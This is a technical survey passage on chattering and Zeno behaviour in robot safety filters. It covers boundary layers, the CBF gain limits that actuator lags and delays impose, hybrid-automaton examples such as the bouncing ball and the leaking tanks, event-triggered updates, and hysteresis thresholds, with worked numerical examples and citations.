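| ρ = 5, μ = 0.05 s | Predicted | Simulated | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (rad/s) | 20 | 19.513 | 2.4% |
| Amplitude | 0.1591 | 0.1655 | 4.0% |

A constant disturbance also shifts the centre of the oscillation by about the disturbance times μ. This estimate is less accurate, and was about 12% too large when the disturbance was a fifth of ρ and 31% too large when it was three fifths.

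The formulas also apply to the wall robot if its switching filter samples fast enough for T to be negligible. Speeds of 1 m/s towards the wall and 0.5 m/s away from it correspond to a relay with ρ = 0.75 m/s and a constant disturbance of 0.25 m/s towards the wall. With two motor lags of 50 ms each, the robot would swing about 2.4 cm either way, roughly three times a second, around a point about 1 cm closer to the wall than the switching surface. A designer could use this estimate to decide how far from the wall to put the surface, adding some allowance for error.

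The describing-function method is less reliable when the motion doesn't resemble a sine wave. A relay with a pure delay τ and equal speeds ρ in both directions makes the robot zigzag, overshooting by exactly ρ·τ each way. The method predicts the correct frequency but an overshoot of only 0.81·ρ·τ. With one lag and no delay, it predicts no lasting oscillation, because the wave never lags enough to sustain one. In practice, a second lag, a delay or sampling usually adds the extra lag needed.

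A continuous command can oscillate too. Martínez-Fuentes, Pérez Ventura and Fridman (2020), in *Chattering analysis of Lipschitz continuous sliding-mode controllers*, studied controllers that integrate a relay's output, so that the command changes at a limited rate and never jumps. With the same two-lag actuator, the predicted amplitude for one of these controllers is roughly proportional to μ², compared with μ for the plain relay, so its chattering is very small when the actuator is fast. But this controller also has a setting for how quickly the machine approaches its target along the sliding surface. With the setting at 3 per second, the predicted amplitude grows without limit as μ approaches one sixth of a second. In a simulation with μ = 0.2 s, the system became unstable.

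## When does a boundary layer stop chattering, and what does it cost?

A boundary layer replaces a relay's jump at the switching surface with a steep slope:

u = ρ·sat(σ/Φ)

The saturation function sat(s) equals s between −1 and 1, −1 below that range, and 1 above it. When σ is more than Φ from zero, the controller uses its full output ρ. Within Φ of zero, the output is proportional to σ, with slope K = ρ/Φ.

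A boundary layer makes the command continuous, but this ends the chattering only if the command's slope is low enough, because real machines contain lags that the designer left out of the model. Boiko showed this in *Analysis of Chattering in Sliding Mode Control Systems* (2011), and a journal version, *Chattering in sliding mode control systems with boundary layer approximation* (2013), reaches the same conclusion. Engineers had widely assumed that a continuous command would be enough. Boiko (2011) credits the boundary layer to a 1983 paper by Slotine and Sastry on robot arms.

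### How low the slope has to be

The describing-function method from the previous section explains the limit. A relay amplifies small waves without bound, so there is always an amplitude at which an oscillation sustains itself. A boundary layer never amplifies a wave by more than K. At the frequency where the actuator and machine together delay a wave by half a cycle, they shrink it to a fraction |W| of its size. If K·|W| is below 1, every wave comes back smaller than it started, and the oscillation dies out.

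Boiko checked this approximate result in two other ways. Popov's stability criterion guarantees that the system settles for any saturating curve whose maximum slope is below a certain limit, though that limit may be lower than necessary. A Poincaré map, which tracks the state through a full cycle, gives the exact conditions under which the state returns to where it began.

One of Boiko's examples is a damped mass on a spring, with σ equal to position plus velocity. The unmodelled actuator has a natural frequency of 100 radians per second, and the critical slope is 99.99. In the table, the first three columns are Boiko's exact results, and the last is a describing-function estimate for ρ = 4.

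| Slope K | Share of each cycle at full output | Frequency (rad/s) | Swing of σ either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 99.99 | – | – | None |
| 100.75 | 10% | 99.93 | 0.041 |
| 121.06 | 50% | 99.64 | 0.046 |
| 493.30 | 90% | 99.35 | 0.051 |

A plain relay would also swing by about 0.051. A layer that is slightly too thin therefore leaves about four fifths of the relay's swing, so making the layer gradually wider brings little benefit until the slope passes the limit. With ρ = 4, the layer has to extend at least 0.04 to each side. (Boiko's text says "less than 0.04", but a thinner layer has a steeper slope, so this must be a slip.)

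### What a low slope costs

A relay with an instant actuator holds σ at exactly zero against a disturbance f. Inside a boundary layer with slope K, σ has to move away from zero before the controller pushes back. The error settles at f/K, so a lower slope makes it larger.

This error is a loss of accuracy compared with an ideal sliding mode, but the real relay in Pérez-Ventura's simulation did not have that accuracy either. With ρ = 5 and two actuator lags of 50 ms, a constant disturbance of 1 moved the centre of the relay's oscillation by 0.045, and σ swung about 0.163 to either side of that centre. The critical slope for the same system is 40, and a boundary layer with half that slope would settle at an error of 0.05 without oscillating.

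### Limits on the barrier gain

A CBF filter limits the robot's speed near the wall to α·h, where h is the remaining distance, so the slope of the band is the barrier gain α. If the motors respond late, the robot's actual speed matches the limit for an earlier, larger distance, and it arrives too fast.

Suppose the motors have a single lag with time constant μ, and let a be the actual speed towards the wall. Then

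dh/dt = −a and μ·da/dt = α·h − a

Trying a solution in which h shrinks as e^(−xt) gives μx² − x + α = 0, so

x = (1 ± √(1 − 4αμ))/(2μ)

If 4αμ is at most 1, both values of x are real and the robot approaches the wall without crossing it. If 4αμ is larger than 1, h oscillates around zero and the robot overshoots, but the oscillation dies out however large α is. With μ = 0.1 s and α = 10 per second, a robot arriving at 1 m/s goes 3 cm past the wall. With α = 2.5 per second, the robot doesn't cross the wall, but the filter has to start slowing it 40 cm away instead of 10 cm.

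With two equal lags, the swings can persist. The previous section showed that at frequency 1/μ, these lags and the robot's motion delay a wave by half a cycle and multiply its size by μ/2. If the slope α exceeds the critical value of 2/μ, the swings therefore grow until the policy's top speed limits them.

A pure delay τ gives dh/dt = −α·h(t − τ). Substituting h = e^(−xt) again gives α = x·e^(−xτ). The right-hand side is at most 1/(e·τ), so a smooth approach requires ατ ≤ 1/e, or about 0.37. A steady oscillation with frequency ω satisfies the equation when ω = α and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, which means ατ = π/2, and above that value the oscillations grow.

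| Response of the motors | No crossing | Crossings that die out | Swings that persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lag μ | αμ ≤ 0.25 | Any larger αμ | Never |
| Two equal lags μ | αμ ≤ 0.15 | αμ between 0.15 and 2 | αμ above 2 |
| Pure delay τ | ατ ≤ 0.37 | ατ between 0.37 and 1.57 | ατ above 1.57 |

Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, gives the same limits for a pure delay and cites the one-lag limit as a known result. The analysis assumes a constant signal before time zero, which holds for the wall robot because its policy commands a constant speed until the filter intervenes. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) adds that the period at the stability limit is four times the delay. A robot that oscillates steadily with a period of 0.4 seconds may therefore have a delay of about 0.1 seconds.

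### A gain for real hardware

Real systems combine several delays. For a given total, a single lag is the worst case, so a simple rule covers any mixture:

α ≤ 1/(4L)

where L is the sum of all lags and delays. Suppose the camera and computer take 50 ms, the motors have a lag of 40 ms and the filter updates every 20 ms. Holding each command for a full step adds a delay of about half a step, or 10 ms. The total is 100 ms, so α can be up to 2.5 per second. An exact calculation for this mixture would allow about 3.4, and permanent swings would start near 20. Between 3.4 and 20, the robot would cross the boundary before settling.

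The robot-arm filter of Hu and colleagues has a gain of 10, so the rule limits the total to 25 ms. Half of the filter's 50 ms control step already equals that limit. The rule is conservative about sampling, so the arm wouldn't necessarily overshoot, but there is little room for slow motors.

In *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021) simulated a robot that follows the filter's velocity command with a one-second lag. The robot avoided two obstacles with α = 0.1 and 0.2 per second, but not with 0.5 or 1. This fits the one-lag limit of 0.25, although four runs are too few to locate the limit precisely.

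Their theorem guarantees safety if α is smaller than λ, the rate at which the tracking error dies out, and if the robot starts far enough from the obstacle for its initial tracking error. The error must die out even while the commanded velocity is changing. A controller that only lags behind doesn't meet this requirement, because it always trails a changing command. This is why α = 0.5 could fail with a lag of one second, even though λ would seem to be 1. Molnar and colleagues advise raising α gradually from zero. A later paper, *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025), keeps the condition λ > α and recommends examining the robot's decay rate before choosing α.

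### Robots with inertia

The limits are tighter when the action sets a force instead of a speed. A common filter for this case, the exponential CBF, requires the second derivative of h to be at least −α²·h − 2α·dh/dt. By the same kind of calculation, a pure delay causes persistent swings when ατ exceeds about 0.65, less than half the earlier limit.

In *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom (2021) happened to simulate a point mass almost exactly at this limit, with α = 5 per second and a delay of 0.13 s. The control forces oscillated during the roughly seven seconds the filter was active, and the mass cut slightly into a round obstacle. Longer delays made the violations worse.

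They then built a filter that needs only an upper bound on the delay. It estimates how far the delayed force could differ from the commanded one and tightens the safety rule accordingly. This reduced the oscillation and kept the mass clear of the obstacle, but the mass took a wider path. Lowering one setting made the forces steadier and the path wider still, while raising it keeps the behavior closer to that of the ordinary filter. There may also be no action that the filter allows, even with unlimited force.

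The α² in the rule is one case of a general pattern. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) studies linear systems in which the action first appears in the nth derivative of h, where n is the number of state variables. While the filter is active, the barrier gains determine the entire motion of such a system. Multiplying all n barrier gains by c multiplies the leading term of the feedback gain by cⁿ. A robot whose state is position and speed has n = 2, so doubling α makes the filter respond four times as strongly to distance.

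### Predicting through a known delay

An engineer who knows the delay can compensate for it instead of lowering α. In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) use a model and a record of recent commands to predict the state at the moment a new command will take effect. The filter then applies its rule to the predicted state, for which there is no delay.

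In one simulation, a car travelled at 20 m/s, 105 m behind another car travelling at 14 m/s. Commands took effect after 1.2 seconds, and the barrier gains were 1 per second. Without prediction, the following car broke both its distance and acceleration limits. With exact prediction, it moved as if there were no delay.

When the filter assumed a delay of only 0.6 seconds, the car broke the distance limit again. Kiss and colleagues fixed this with an extra margin that grows near the boundary. They prove that the system stays in the safe set if the margin is large enough to cover the effect of the prediction error, and in a somewhat larger set otherwise. The proof assumes that the commands already on their way when the filter starts are safe, since the filter can't cancel them.

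### Why the band has to lie inside the safe set

Designers of ordinary sliding-mode controllers centre the boundary layer on the surface because an error to either side is equally bad, but at a safety boundary an error to one side means a collision.

The wall robot's switching filter commands either 1 m/s forward or 0.5 m/s backward. Suppose an engineer smooths it with a boundary layer centred on the wall. To keep the slope of commanded speed against position at 2.5 per second, the layer has to extend 30 cm to each side. At the wall, the commanded speed is halfway between the two values, so the robot is still moving forward at 0.25 m/s. It comes to rest 10 cm past the wall. Moving the whole layer inside the safe set prevents this, but the robot then stops 20 cm short of the wall.

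A CBF filter does better because it calculates its correction from the policy's command. Whatever the command, the band ends at h = 0, where the allowed speed towards the wall is zero. A steady drift d towards the wall still moves the resting place d/α past it, as on the sloping floor in the section on overshoot. To prevent this, the filter can apply its rule to h − m instead of h, where the inward margin m is at least d/α.

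Combining this with α ≤ 1/(4L) shows how much space a slow machine needs:

- The band in which the filter slows a robot with top speed c is at least 4·c·L wide.
- The margin that the robot can't use at all is at least 4·d·L wide.

With a total lag of 0.1 s, a top speed of 1 m/s and a drift of 5 cm/s, the band is 40 cm wide and the margin is 2 cm. Faster motors and sensors shorten the lag, which reduces both in proportion.

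Chinelato and Angélico (2020), in *Sliding Mode Control Barrier Function*, combine a CBF filter with a sliding-mode controller. Their filter acts on a mixture of h and its rate of change:

S = dh/dt + λ·(h − h_d)

where h_d is the target value of h and λ sets how quickly h approaches it. A saturation function with layer width Φ replaces the sign function. They point out that without the layer h_d could be zero, but with it h_d has to be somewhat larger to keep h from going negative.

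In one simulation, an exponential CBF kept a pendulum within the required 5 degrees of upright when the model was correct, but not when the real masses were 60% larger than modeled. The sliding-mode version kept to the limit with the larger masses. It also worked for a magnetically levitated plate 30% heavier than the model assumed.

The proof does not cover the margins they used. For the pendulum, Φ was 0.1 and λ was 10, so the layer allows h to settle up to Φ/λ = 0.01 below its target. They set the margin h_d to 0.0001 by trial. A margin of 0.01 was impossible, because h is only 0.0076 when the pendulum is upright. If the model error stayed at the largest value they allowed for, and the controller used the smallest gain their condition permits, the pendulum could settle about half a degree past its limit. Their simulations show that the errors they tried were milder than that. They did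 not model actuator lag or measurement noise, and they left tests on a physical system to future work.

### Measurement noise

A boundary layer multiplies measurement noise by its slope. If the wall robot's distance sensor fluctuates by 1 cm, a filter with α = 2.5 changes the speed command by 2.5 cm/s, which hardly matters. With α = 100, the command changes by 1 m/s and the robot chatters again.

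Chen and Chen (2008) simulated a controller with a boundary layer 0.05 wide in *A New Design for Chattering Reduction in Sliding Mode Control*. The command was smooth with perfect measurements, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 made it chatter severely, although the state stayed close to zero. They explain that a layer fails when the noise is larger than its width. The noise here was 50 times smaller than the width, but calculating σ from several state variables probably amplified it.

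Chen and Chen's alternative uses an integrator to smooth the relay's output, as some controllers in the previous section do. In the same noisy simulation, it controlled the state almost as well without visible chattering. The designer no longer has to balance smoothness against accuracy when choosing a layer width, but the controller needs a derivative that it can't measure directly, so Chen and Chen add an observer to estimate it. They prove that the state ends up in a small region around the target. A safety filter would need an inward margin to cover that region.

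No method completely removes the chattering that noise causes. Hanan, Jbara and Levant (2023), in *Low-Chattering Discretization of Sliding Modes*, explain that a controller can't distinguish a change in the noise from a real change in the state. Reducing this chattering therefore makes the controller respond less well to real changes.

### Higher-order sliding modes

Chen and Chen's integrator belongs to a wider family of methods. An ordinary sliding mode holds σ at zero, while a second-order sliding mode also holds its rate of change at zero. The best-known controller of this kind, super-twisting, moves the switching into an integrated term v:

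u = −k₁·√|σ|·sign(σ) + v, where dv/dt = −k₂·sign(σ)

If the actuator responds instantly and the measurements are perfect, it brings σ to exactly zero in finite time, even against an unknown disturbance, and its command never jumps. A boundary layer can't do this. The guarantee requires a known bound on how fast the disturbance changes, so it doesn't cover a sudden shove.

The guarantee also fails once the actuator has lags. The command is continuous, but the square root is infinitely steep at zero, so it amplifies small waves without limit. According to the formulas of Martínez-Fuentes and colleagues, super-twisting with their gains and two lags of 50 ms swings by 0.070, compared with 0.159 for a relay with ρ = 5. Its swing grows with the square of the lag μ, while the relay's grows in proportion to μ, so the advantage disappears at lags of about 0.11 s. The comparison is rough because the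 two controllers resist different kinds of disturbance. Martínez-Fuentes and colleagues credit Utkin with an earlier example in which super-twisting swung more than a relay.

The smoother controller from the previous section swings by only 0.015 with the same lags, but its approach rate must stay below 1/(2μ), which is 10 per second here.

A single lag can be enough to keep a second-order controller oscillating, as *Design and Application of Energy-saving Sub-Optimal Sliding Mode Control* shows for its own design, whereas an ordinary CBF filter with one lag always settles. A second-order sliding mode gives a safety filter better resistance to smooth disturbances, but the designer has to place the surface far enough inside the safe set to contain the remaining oscillation.

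### Implicit discretization

The implicit (backward Euler) controllers from the previous section can remove sampling-induced chattering without a fixed boundary layer.

Hanan and colleagues explain that the method, in its pure form, needs an exact model of the system and has to solve an equation at every step. Practical versions predict the next state approximately, but they still need a fairly detailed model and a step length known in advance. The basic proofs show that the system remains stable and withstands certain disturbances, but engineers usually have to determine its accuracy under noise by experiment.

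They propose a simpler scheme that needs only bounds on the system. For a scalar system dx/dt = f + g·u, with f between −1 and 1 and g between 1 and 1.5, the controller applies

u = −2·sat(x/(4T))

at each step of length T. This is a boundary layer that gets thinner as sampling gets faster. A constant f leaves x at 2T·f/g, which is 2 mm for T = 1 ms, f = g = 1 and x in metres. They prove for a broad class of such schemes that the motion approaches the ideal sliding mode as T goes to zero.

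Neither method accounts for a slow actuator. An implicit controller is designed to reach the surface in one time step T, so it behaves like a boundary layer with slope 1/T near the surface. A 10 ms step gives a slope of 100 per second, but two motor lags of 50 ms each limit the stable slope to 40 per second. The robot would therefore oscillate permanently, and faster sampling would make the slope steeper.

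## Can a filter switch infinitely often in a finite time?

A digital filter can't, because it changes its action at most once per update. The wall robot's switching filter, with ten updates a second, changes the robot's direction about seven times a second. But theorists often analyse filters in continuous time, where the number of updates is unlimited and a model can predict infinitely many switches within a few seconds. The model makes no predictions beyond the time at which those switches accumulate, so a safety proof based on it doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

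Such models belong to the theory of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. A hybrid system has several modes, an equation of motion for each, and conditions for switching between them. *Modeling of Hybrid Systems*, by Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry, gives the example of a room with a thermostat, whose modes are "heating" and "no heating". A robot with a switching filter has the modes "policy" and "backup". Zeno behaviour means infinitely many switches in a finite time. It is named after Zeno of Elea, the Greek philosopher who argued that motion is paradoxical.

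### A bouncing ball and two leaking tanks

The standard example is a ball that loses a fixed share of its speed at every bounce. Johansson's *Zeno Hybrid Automata* uses a ball that leaves the ground at 10 m/s and keeps half its speed each time, with gravity rounded to 10 m/s². The first flight lasts 2 seconds, and each later flight lasts half as long as the one before. The flight times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 seconds, so the ball bounces infinitely often in that time.

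A switching filter can produce the same series. Suppose the action sets the wall robot's acceleration, and the policy always accelerates towards the wall at 1 m/s². Once the robot crosses the switching surface, the backup brakes at 4 m/s² until the robot stops, then accelerates it away at 1 m/s². A robot that crosses at speed v stops v²/8 past the surface and returns across it at v/2. The policy then turns it around, and it crosses again at v/2. If the first crossing is at 0.4 m/s, the robot goes 2 cm past the surface, and in this model the filter switches infinitely often within 1.4 seconds.

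In the second standard example, two tanks leak and a single pipe can fill only one at a time. Johansson, Lygeros and colleagues (2000), in *Hybrid Automata*, credit the example to Alur and Henzinger. A controller has to keep each tank above a minimum volume, so it redirects the pipe to whichever tank has just reached its minimum. In Johansson's lecture, the tanks lose 2 and 3 units per second, the pipe supplies 4 units per second, and both tanks start at 2 units with a minimum of 1.

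The pipe fills tank 1 for 0.33 seconds, tank 2 for 0.83, then each tank in turn for 0.28, 0.28, 0.09 and 0.09 seconds, and so on, with each later pair of intervals a third as long as the one before. These infinitely many intervals add up to exactly 2 seconds. The tanks together lose one unit per second more than the pipe supplies, and they start with a combined two units above their minimum levels. After 2 seconds at least one tank must fall below its minimum, but the model's run never goes past that point, so a safety check of the entire run would find no violation.

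### Shrinking intervals, sliding and sampling

Researchers use "Zeno" and "chattering" for several kinds of rapid switching that have different causes.

| Kind of switching | Time between switches | Switches in a finite time |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking intervals (bouncing ball) | Shrinks towards zero | Infinitely many |
| Ideal sliding mode | Zero once the state reaches the surface | Infinitely many, all at one instant |
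| Sampled switching (wall robot) | At least one update period | A limited number |

The wall robot's original switching filter would enter an ideal sliding mode if it could update infinitely fast.

In *Behavior Based Robotics Using Regularized Hybrid Automata*, Egerstedt, Johansson and colleagues (1999) found this problem in an early relative of the switching filter. Their robot headed for a goal until an obstacle came within a set distance, then steered directly away from it. They added a third mode that moves the robot along the boundary between the two behaviours by following Filippov's average of the two directions. In simulations of a Nomad 200 robot, the two-mode version chattered around the obstacle, while the three-mode version took a path about as smooth as one that blended the two behaviours. They compared plotted paths and did not report measurements of smoothness.

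A sampled filter never shows Zeno behaviour, but its switching can still damage a machine. At 1,000 updates a second, the wall robot's command would change direction 667 times a second.

### What happens after the last switch

A real ball still exists after 4 seconds, so theorists extend the model past the Zeno time by regularizing it, which means adding a small realistic detail that makes the number of switches finite. They then study what happens as the detail shrinks to zero. *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation control* (2013) describes two such details from earlier work on the ball and the tanks: a delay of ε before each switch, and a spatial threshold that the state has to pass before the next switch. A third option is to smooth the dynamics, as Egerstedt and colleagues did by replacing the hard ground with a stiff spring. In their simulation, the ball came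 to rest on the ground, as expected.

For the tanks, the choice of detail changes the outcome. Suppose the pipe must stay at each tank for at least ε seconds. Once both tanks are at their minimums, the pipe spends equal time at each, so each receives 2 units per second on average. Suppose instead that the two volumes, plotted as a point in the plane, must move a distance ε between switches. The point moves faster while the pipe fills tank 1, so the pipe spends only 38% of the time there. These are the resulting rates in the limit of small ε:

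| Added detail | Tank 1 | Tank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time between switches | Stays at its minimum | Loses 1 unit per second |
| Minimum movement between switches | Loses 0.47 units per second | Loses 0.53 units per second |

Johansson, Egerstedt and colleagues (1999) concluded in *On the regularization of Zeno hybrid automata* that different regularizations may extend the same model in different ways. Johansson, Lygeros and colleagues explain that for real tanks, the outcome depends on how the switch behaves, which the original model leaves out.

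The wall robot's case is simpler because both of its modes push it back towards the same surface, so either detail keeps it close to it. The tanks are more like the robot between two closing walls, where no action satisfies both constraints. If a filter's model shows Zeno behaviour near such a conflict, the engineer has to model the actual computer and actuator to find out which constraint fails.

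A Zeno model can also cut off events unrelated to the switching. *Prolongation and stability of Zeno solutions to hybrid dynamical systems* (2015) illustrates this with two balls that do not interact, dropped from different heights. In the usual framework, the combined model ends when the first ball comes to rest, even though the other is still bouncing. The paper proposes an extension that continues each solution from the point where its switches accumulate.

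### Filters that update only when necessary

Updating at fixed intervals prevents Zeno behaviour, but it uses computing time, battery power and wireless capacity even when nothing is happening. Event-triggered control holds each action until a measured condition, the trigger, is met. How often it updates then depends on the motion, so the designer has to prove that updates do not come too close together. Designers usually do this by proving a minimum inter-event time, a positive lower bound on the time between successive updates.

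Taylor, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions*, show that a natural trigger for safety has no such bound. In their counterexample, a point x in the plane circles the origin at one radian per second, and the action u moves it outwards. The safe set is the disc of radius 1, with h = 1 − |x|², so

dh/dt = −2·|x|²·u

The controller u = h/2 gives dh/dt = −|x|²·h, which satisfies the CBF rule with α = 1. The point spirals outwards more and more slowly and never crosses the circle.

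The event-triggered version measures x, holds u constant and measures again once the point has moved a distance e from the last measurement, where

2·r³·e = σ·h

Here r is a radius slightly larger than 1, and σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much extra speed towards the boundary the designer accepts. Inside the disc, this trigger guarantees dh/dt ≥ −(1 + σ)·h, so the point stays safe.

To prove that the updates get arbitrarily close together, Taylor and colleagues suppose that at least τ seconds always pass between them, and derive a contradiction:

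1. With u held constant, the point eventually moves too far from its last measured position, so there is always another update.
2. h keeps falling but can't go below zero. If it levelled off above zero, it would still lose a fixed amount in every interval of length τ, so it must approach zero.
3. Near the circle, the point still moves at about one unit per second, but the distance it may move before the next update approaches zero. It eventually covers that distance in less than τ seconds.

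With r = 1.1 and σ = 0.5, the approximate times are:

| h | Time since h was 0.1 | Time to the next update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 s | 19 ms |
| 0.01 | 2.4 s | 1.9 ms |
| 0.001 | 4.7 s | 0.19 ms |
| 0.000005 | 10 s | 0.001 ms |

The filter needs about a million updates in those ten seconds. This still isn't Zeno behaviour, because h and the time between updates both stay above zero at every finite time.

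### Why safety differs from stabilization

Event-triggered control was originally a way to bring a system to rest at a target. Near the target, the permitted error shrinks, but so does the system's speed, so the time between updates need not shrink. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system need not come to rest at a safety boundary. A robot driving straight at a wall under a CBF filter slows down as it approaches, so it behaves like a system near a target. But if it is also moving along the wall at 0.6 m/s, it keeps that speed however close it gets.

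In the disc example, motion along the boundary is harmless because the controller depends only on h. A trigger could monitor h and update when it falls to h₀/(1 + σ), where h₀ is the value of h at the last measurement. Since h falls at a rate of at most h₀, this takes at least σ/(1 + σ) seconds, or a third of a second with σ = 0.5. The same safety bound holds. The counterexample therefore rules out the general recipe, which counts movement in every direction, but this system doesn't need fast updates. Along an irregular obstacle, the safe action changes with position, and a trigger that ignored sideways motion could miss this change.

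### Buying time with a margin

Taylor and colleagues restore a minimum time by requiring the controller to push inwards at the boundary. For a linear rule, their condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α·h + d − L·e

where d is a positive constant and L measures how much an outdated measurement can weaken the correction. The trigger can now tolerate an error of σ·d/L even at h = 0. If the system never moves faster than F, the time between updates is at least

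τ = σ·d/(L·F)

The disc controller doesn't push inwards at the circle. For such cases, the paper replaces h with h + b, where b is a small positive number. This gives d = α·b, but the proof then guarantees only that the state stays in the larger set where h ≥ −b. With b = 0.05 and the same r and σ, the guaranteed disc grows from radius 1 to about 1.025, and the minimum time between updates is about 8 ms. A larger b allows more time between updates. In the paper's simulation, both triggers kept the point in the original disc, but only the new one kept the time between updates above the theoretical bound. If the original boundary is a hard limit, the designer can build the controller for a slightly smaller set, so that the enlarged set ends at the real boundary.

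A projection filter also needs a margin to keep its trigger from firing again immediately. Kishida (2023) explains in *Greedy Synthesis of Event- and Self-Triggered Controls with Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function* that the smallest correction leaves no slack, so a trigger that fires at zero slack can fire again at the moment of the update. For example, when the wall robot's filter allows a speed of exactly 2h, the robot breaks the rule as soon as it moves.

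Kishida requires a slack of at least ε at every update. If ε is 0.1 m/s, the wall robot may drive at 2h − 0.1. Its updates are then at least 50 ms apart, but it stops 5 cm from the wall. In Kishida's simulation of a body with inertia, two versions of the method needed 24 and 26 updates in 15 seconds. Both kept the body safe but took longer paths than the controllers that updated continuously.

### A filter that switches itself off

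Ong and Ames (2023), in *Intermittent Safety Filters for Event-Triggered Safety Maneuvers*, took their approach from satellites, which coast for hours and fire their thrusters only to correct their orbits. Their filter monitors the quantity

Ξ = dh/dt + α·h

where dh/dt is the rate under the policy's own action and the worst possible disturbance. The filter switches on when Ξ falls to zero. It then requires h to rise at a rate of at least b, instead of merely limiting its fall, and switches off once Ξ reaches a positive value c. (The paper prints the switch-off condition with the inequality reversed, which would turn the filter off at once.) If Ξ can fall by at most K per second, the filter stays off for at least c/K seconds.

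The wall robot illustrates the drawback of this. With α = 2, c = 0.2 and b = 0.1, in matching units, the filter switches on 50 cm from the wall. The robot backs away at 0.1 m/s for one second, the filter switches off at 60 cm, and the policy drives the robot forward again for 0.1 seconds. The fast chattering is gone, but the robot swings back and forth by 10 cm indefinitely and never gets closer than 50 cm. An ordinary CBF filter would let it approach the wall smoothly.

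Ong and Ames simulated a satellite that had to stay between 1.6 and 2.4 mean radii from the centre of the asteroid Itokawa. They treated each thruster firing as an instant change of velocity. A trigger that fired only when the safety rule was about to fail needed 267 firings in 2,400 hours, or about one every nine hours. A second design fired in pairs. The first firing moved the satellite towards a safer orbit, and the second could come early if that was likely to lengthen the average wait between firings. This design needed 215 firings, 19.5% fewer, but such a saving is not guaranteed in general.

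These simulations tested the thruster triggers. The evidence for the on-off filter is a proof, which assumes that the filter always has an allowed action and that, far enough inside the safe set, the policy satisfies the safety rule with margin c.

### What a proof of no Zeno behaviour promises

*Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus* (Nowzari, Garcia and Cortés, 2017) uses three sequences to show how much such proofs can differ. In each, n counts the updates.

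| Time between updates (s) | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/n² | Infinitely many updates within 1.65 s |
| 1/n | Never infinitely many in a finite time, but no minimum time |
| c + 1/n | Never less than c seconds apart |

A filter can be proven free of Zeno behaviour and still switch faster than its hardware can follow. For example, if the nth gap between switches lasts 1/n seconds, the gaps add up to infinity, so the filter never switches infinitely often in a finite time. But after about 7.5 seconds the gaps are shorter than a millisecond, which is too short for a controller that updates 1,000 times a second. Nowzari and colleagues therefore consider a design fully implementable only if it has a positive minimum inter-event time, and the hardware must also be able to act within that time. A proven minimum of one microsecond would be too short for a motor that takes 50 ms to respond.

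Taylor and colleagues note that safety doesn't require ruling out Zeno behaviour, because their definition only requires the state to stay in the safe set for as long as the solution exists. The two leaking tanks are safe by that definition because the solution ends just before a tank falls below its minimum. To guarantee safety for the whole mission, a designer also has to prove that the solution exists for all time, and a minimum inter-event time helps to do that.

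The minimum times in this section also assume that measurements are exact and that the filter checks its trigger continuously. A digital filter checks the trigger only at its updates, so it can detect the trigger almost a full update period late.

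## Do hysteresis and minimum waiting times stop the switching?

A switching filter with a single threshold can change controllers as often as its update rate allows. Hysteresis adds a second threshold, so the backup takes over at one distance from the wall and returns control at a larger one. A minimum waiting time, or dwell time, prevents another switch until a set period has passed. Both limit how often the filter switches, but neither ends the switching at the wall, because the policy drives the robot back to the threshold each time it regains control.

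### Two thresholds at the wall

Suppose the backup engages when the robot is m metres from the wall and releases it at m + D. The policy approaches at speed c and the backup retreats at speed b. If the filter updates so fast that sampling doesn't matter, a full cycle lasts

D/c + D/b

With D = 0.1 m, c = 1 m/s and b = 0.5 m/s, this is 0.3 seconds.

| Band D | Length of a cycle | Reversals per second |
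|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.03 s | 67 |
| 10 cm | 0.3 s | 6.7 |
| 50 cm | 1.5 s | 1.3 |
| 1 m | 3 s | 0.67 |

At 1,000 updates a second, the single-threshold filter reversed the robot 667 times a second, so even a 1 cm hysteresis band removes nine tenths of the reversals. But each reversal still changes the command by 1.5 m/s, and a wider band makes the robot move back and forth over a longer distance. The policy is in control for the same share of the time however wide the band is, so the robot makes no more progress than before.

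Sampling widens the swing by up to (b + c)·T, as it does with a single threshold. At ten updates a second (T = 0.1 s), a 10 cm band can produce a swing of up to 25 cm. Such a narrow band helps little at this rate, since the original filter already had a cycle of 0.3 seconds.

### Placing the lower threshold

The lower threshold has to leave room for the distance the robot covers before the next sample and for its braking distance. If the backup can brake at A metres per second squared, then

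m ≥ c·T + c²/(2A)

With A = 4 m/s², the wall robot needs 10 cm for the sampling period and 12.5 cm for braking. If a motor or computer responds late, the robot also needs a distance equal to that delay multiplied by c. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common version of the sampling distance, in which designers shrink the region where the backup can recover by the largest change possible in one time step.

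In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) calculated both thresholds for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. The backup engages if the next step would leave a full-speed rover less than 41 cm from an obstacle: 20 cm for braking, 20 cm of clearance and 1 cm for gaps between the sensors. The policy regains control at 81 cm. The extra 40 cm is the distance the rover can cover in five steps at top speed.

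The formula's reliability depends on how accurately it models the machine. Jäger and colleagues tested a filter on a robot that had to stay within 1 m of a path while they injected steering faults. In simulations that matched the filter's model, predicting one 50 ms step ahead kept the robot within the limit. With the same setting, the real robot strayed by 5.4 to 11.4 m. When the filter predicted 15 steps ahead, it engaged the backup earlier and the robot stayed within 0.7 m.

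### From a band to a minimum time

The wall calculation generalizes to any filter that switches when a score, such as the distance to the wall, crosses a threshold. After each switch, the score must cross the whole band between the two thresholds before the filter can switch again. If the band is D wide and the score never changes faster than M per second, this takes at least D/M seconds. For the wall robot with a 10 cm band, the minimum is 0.1 seconds.

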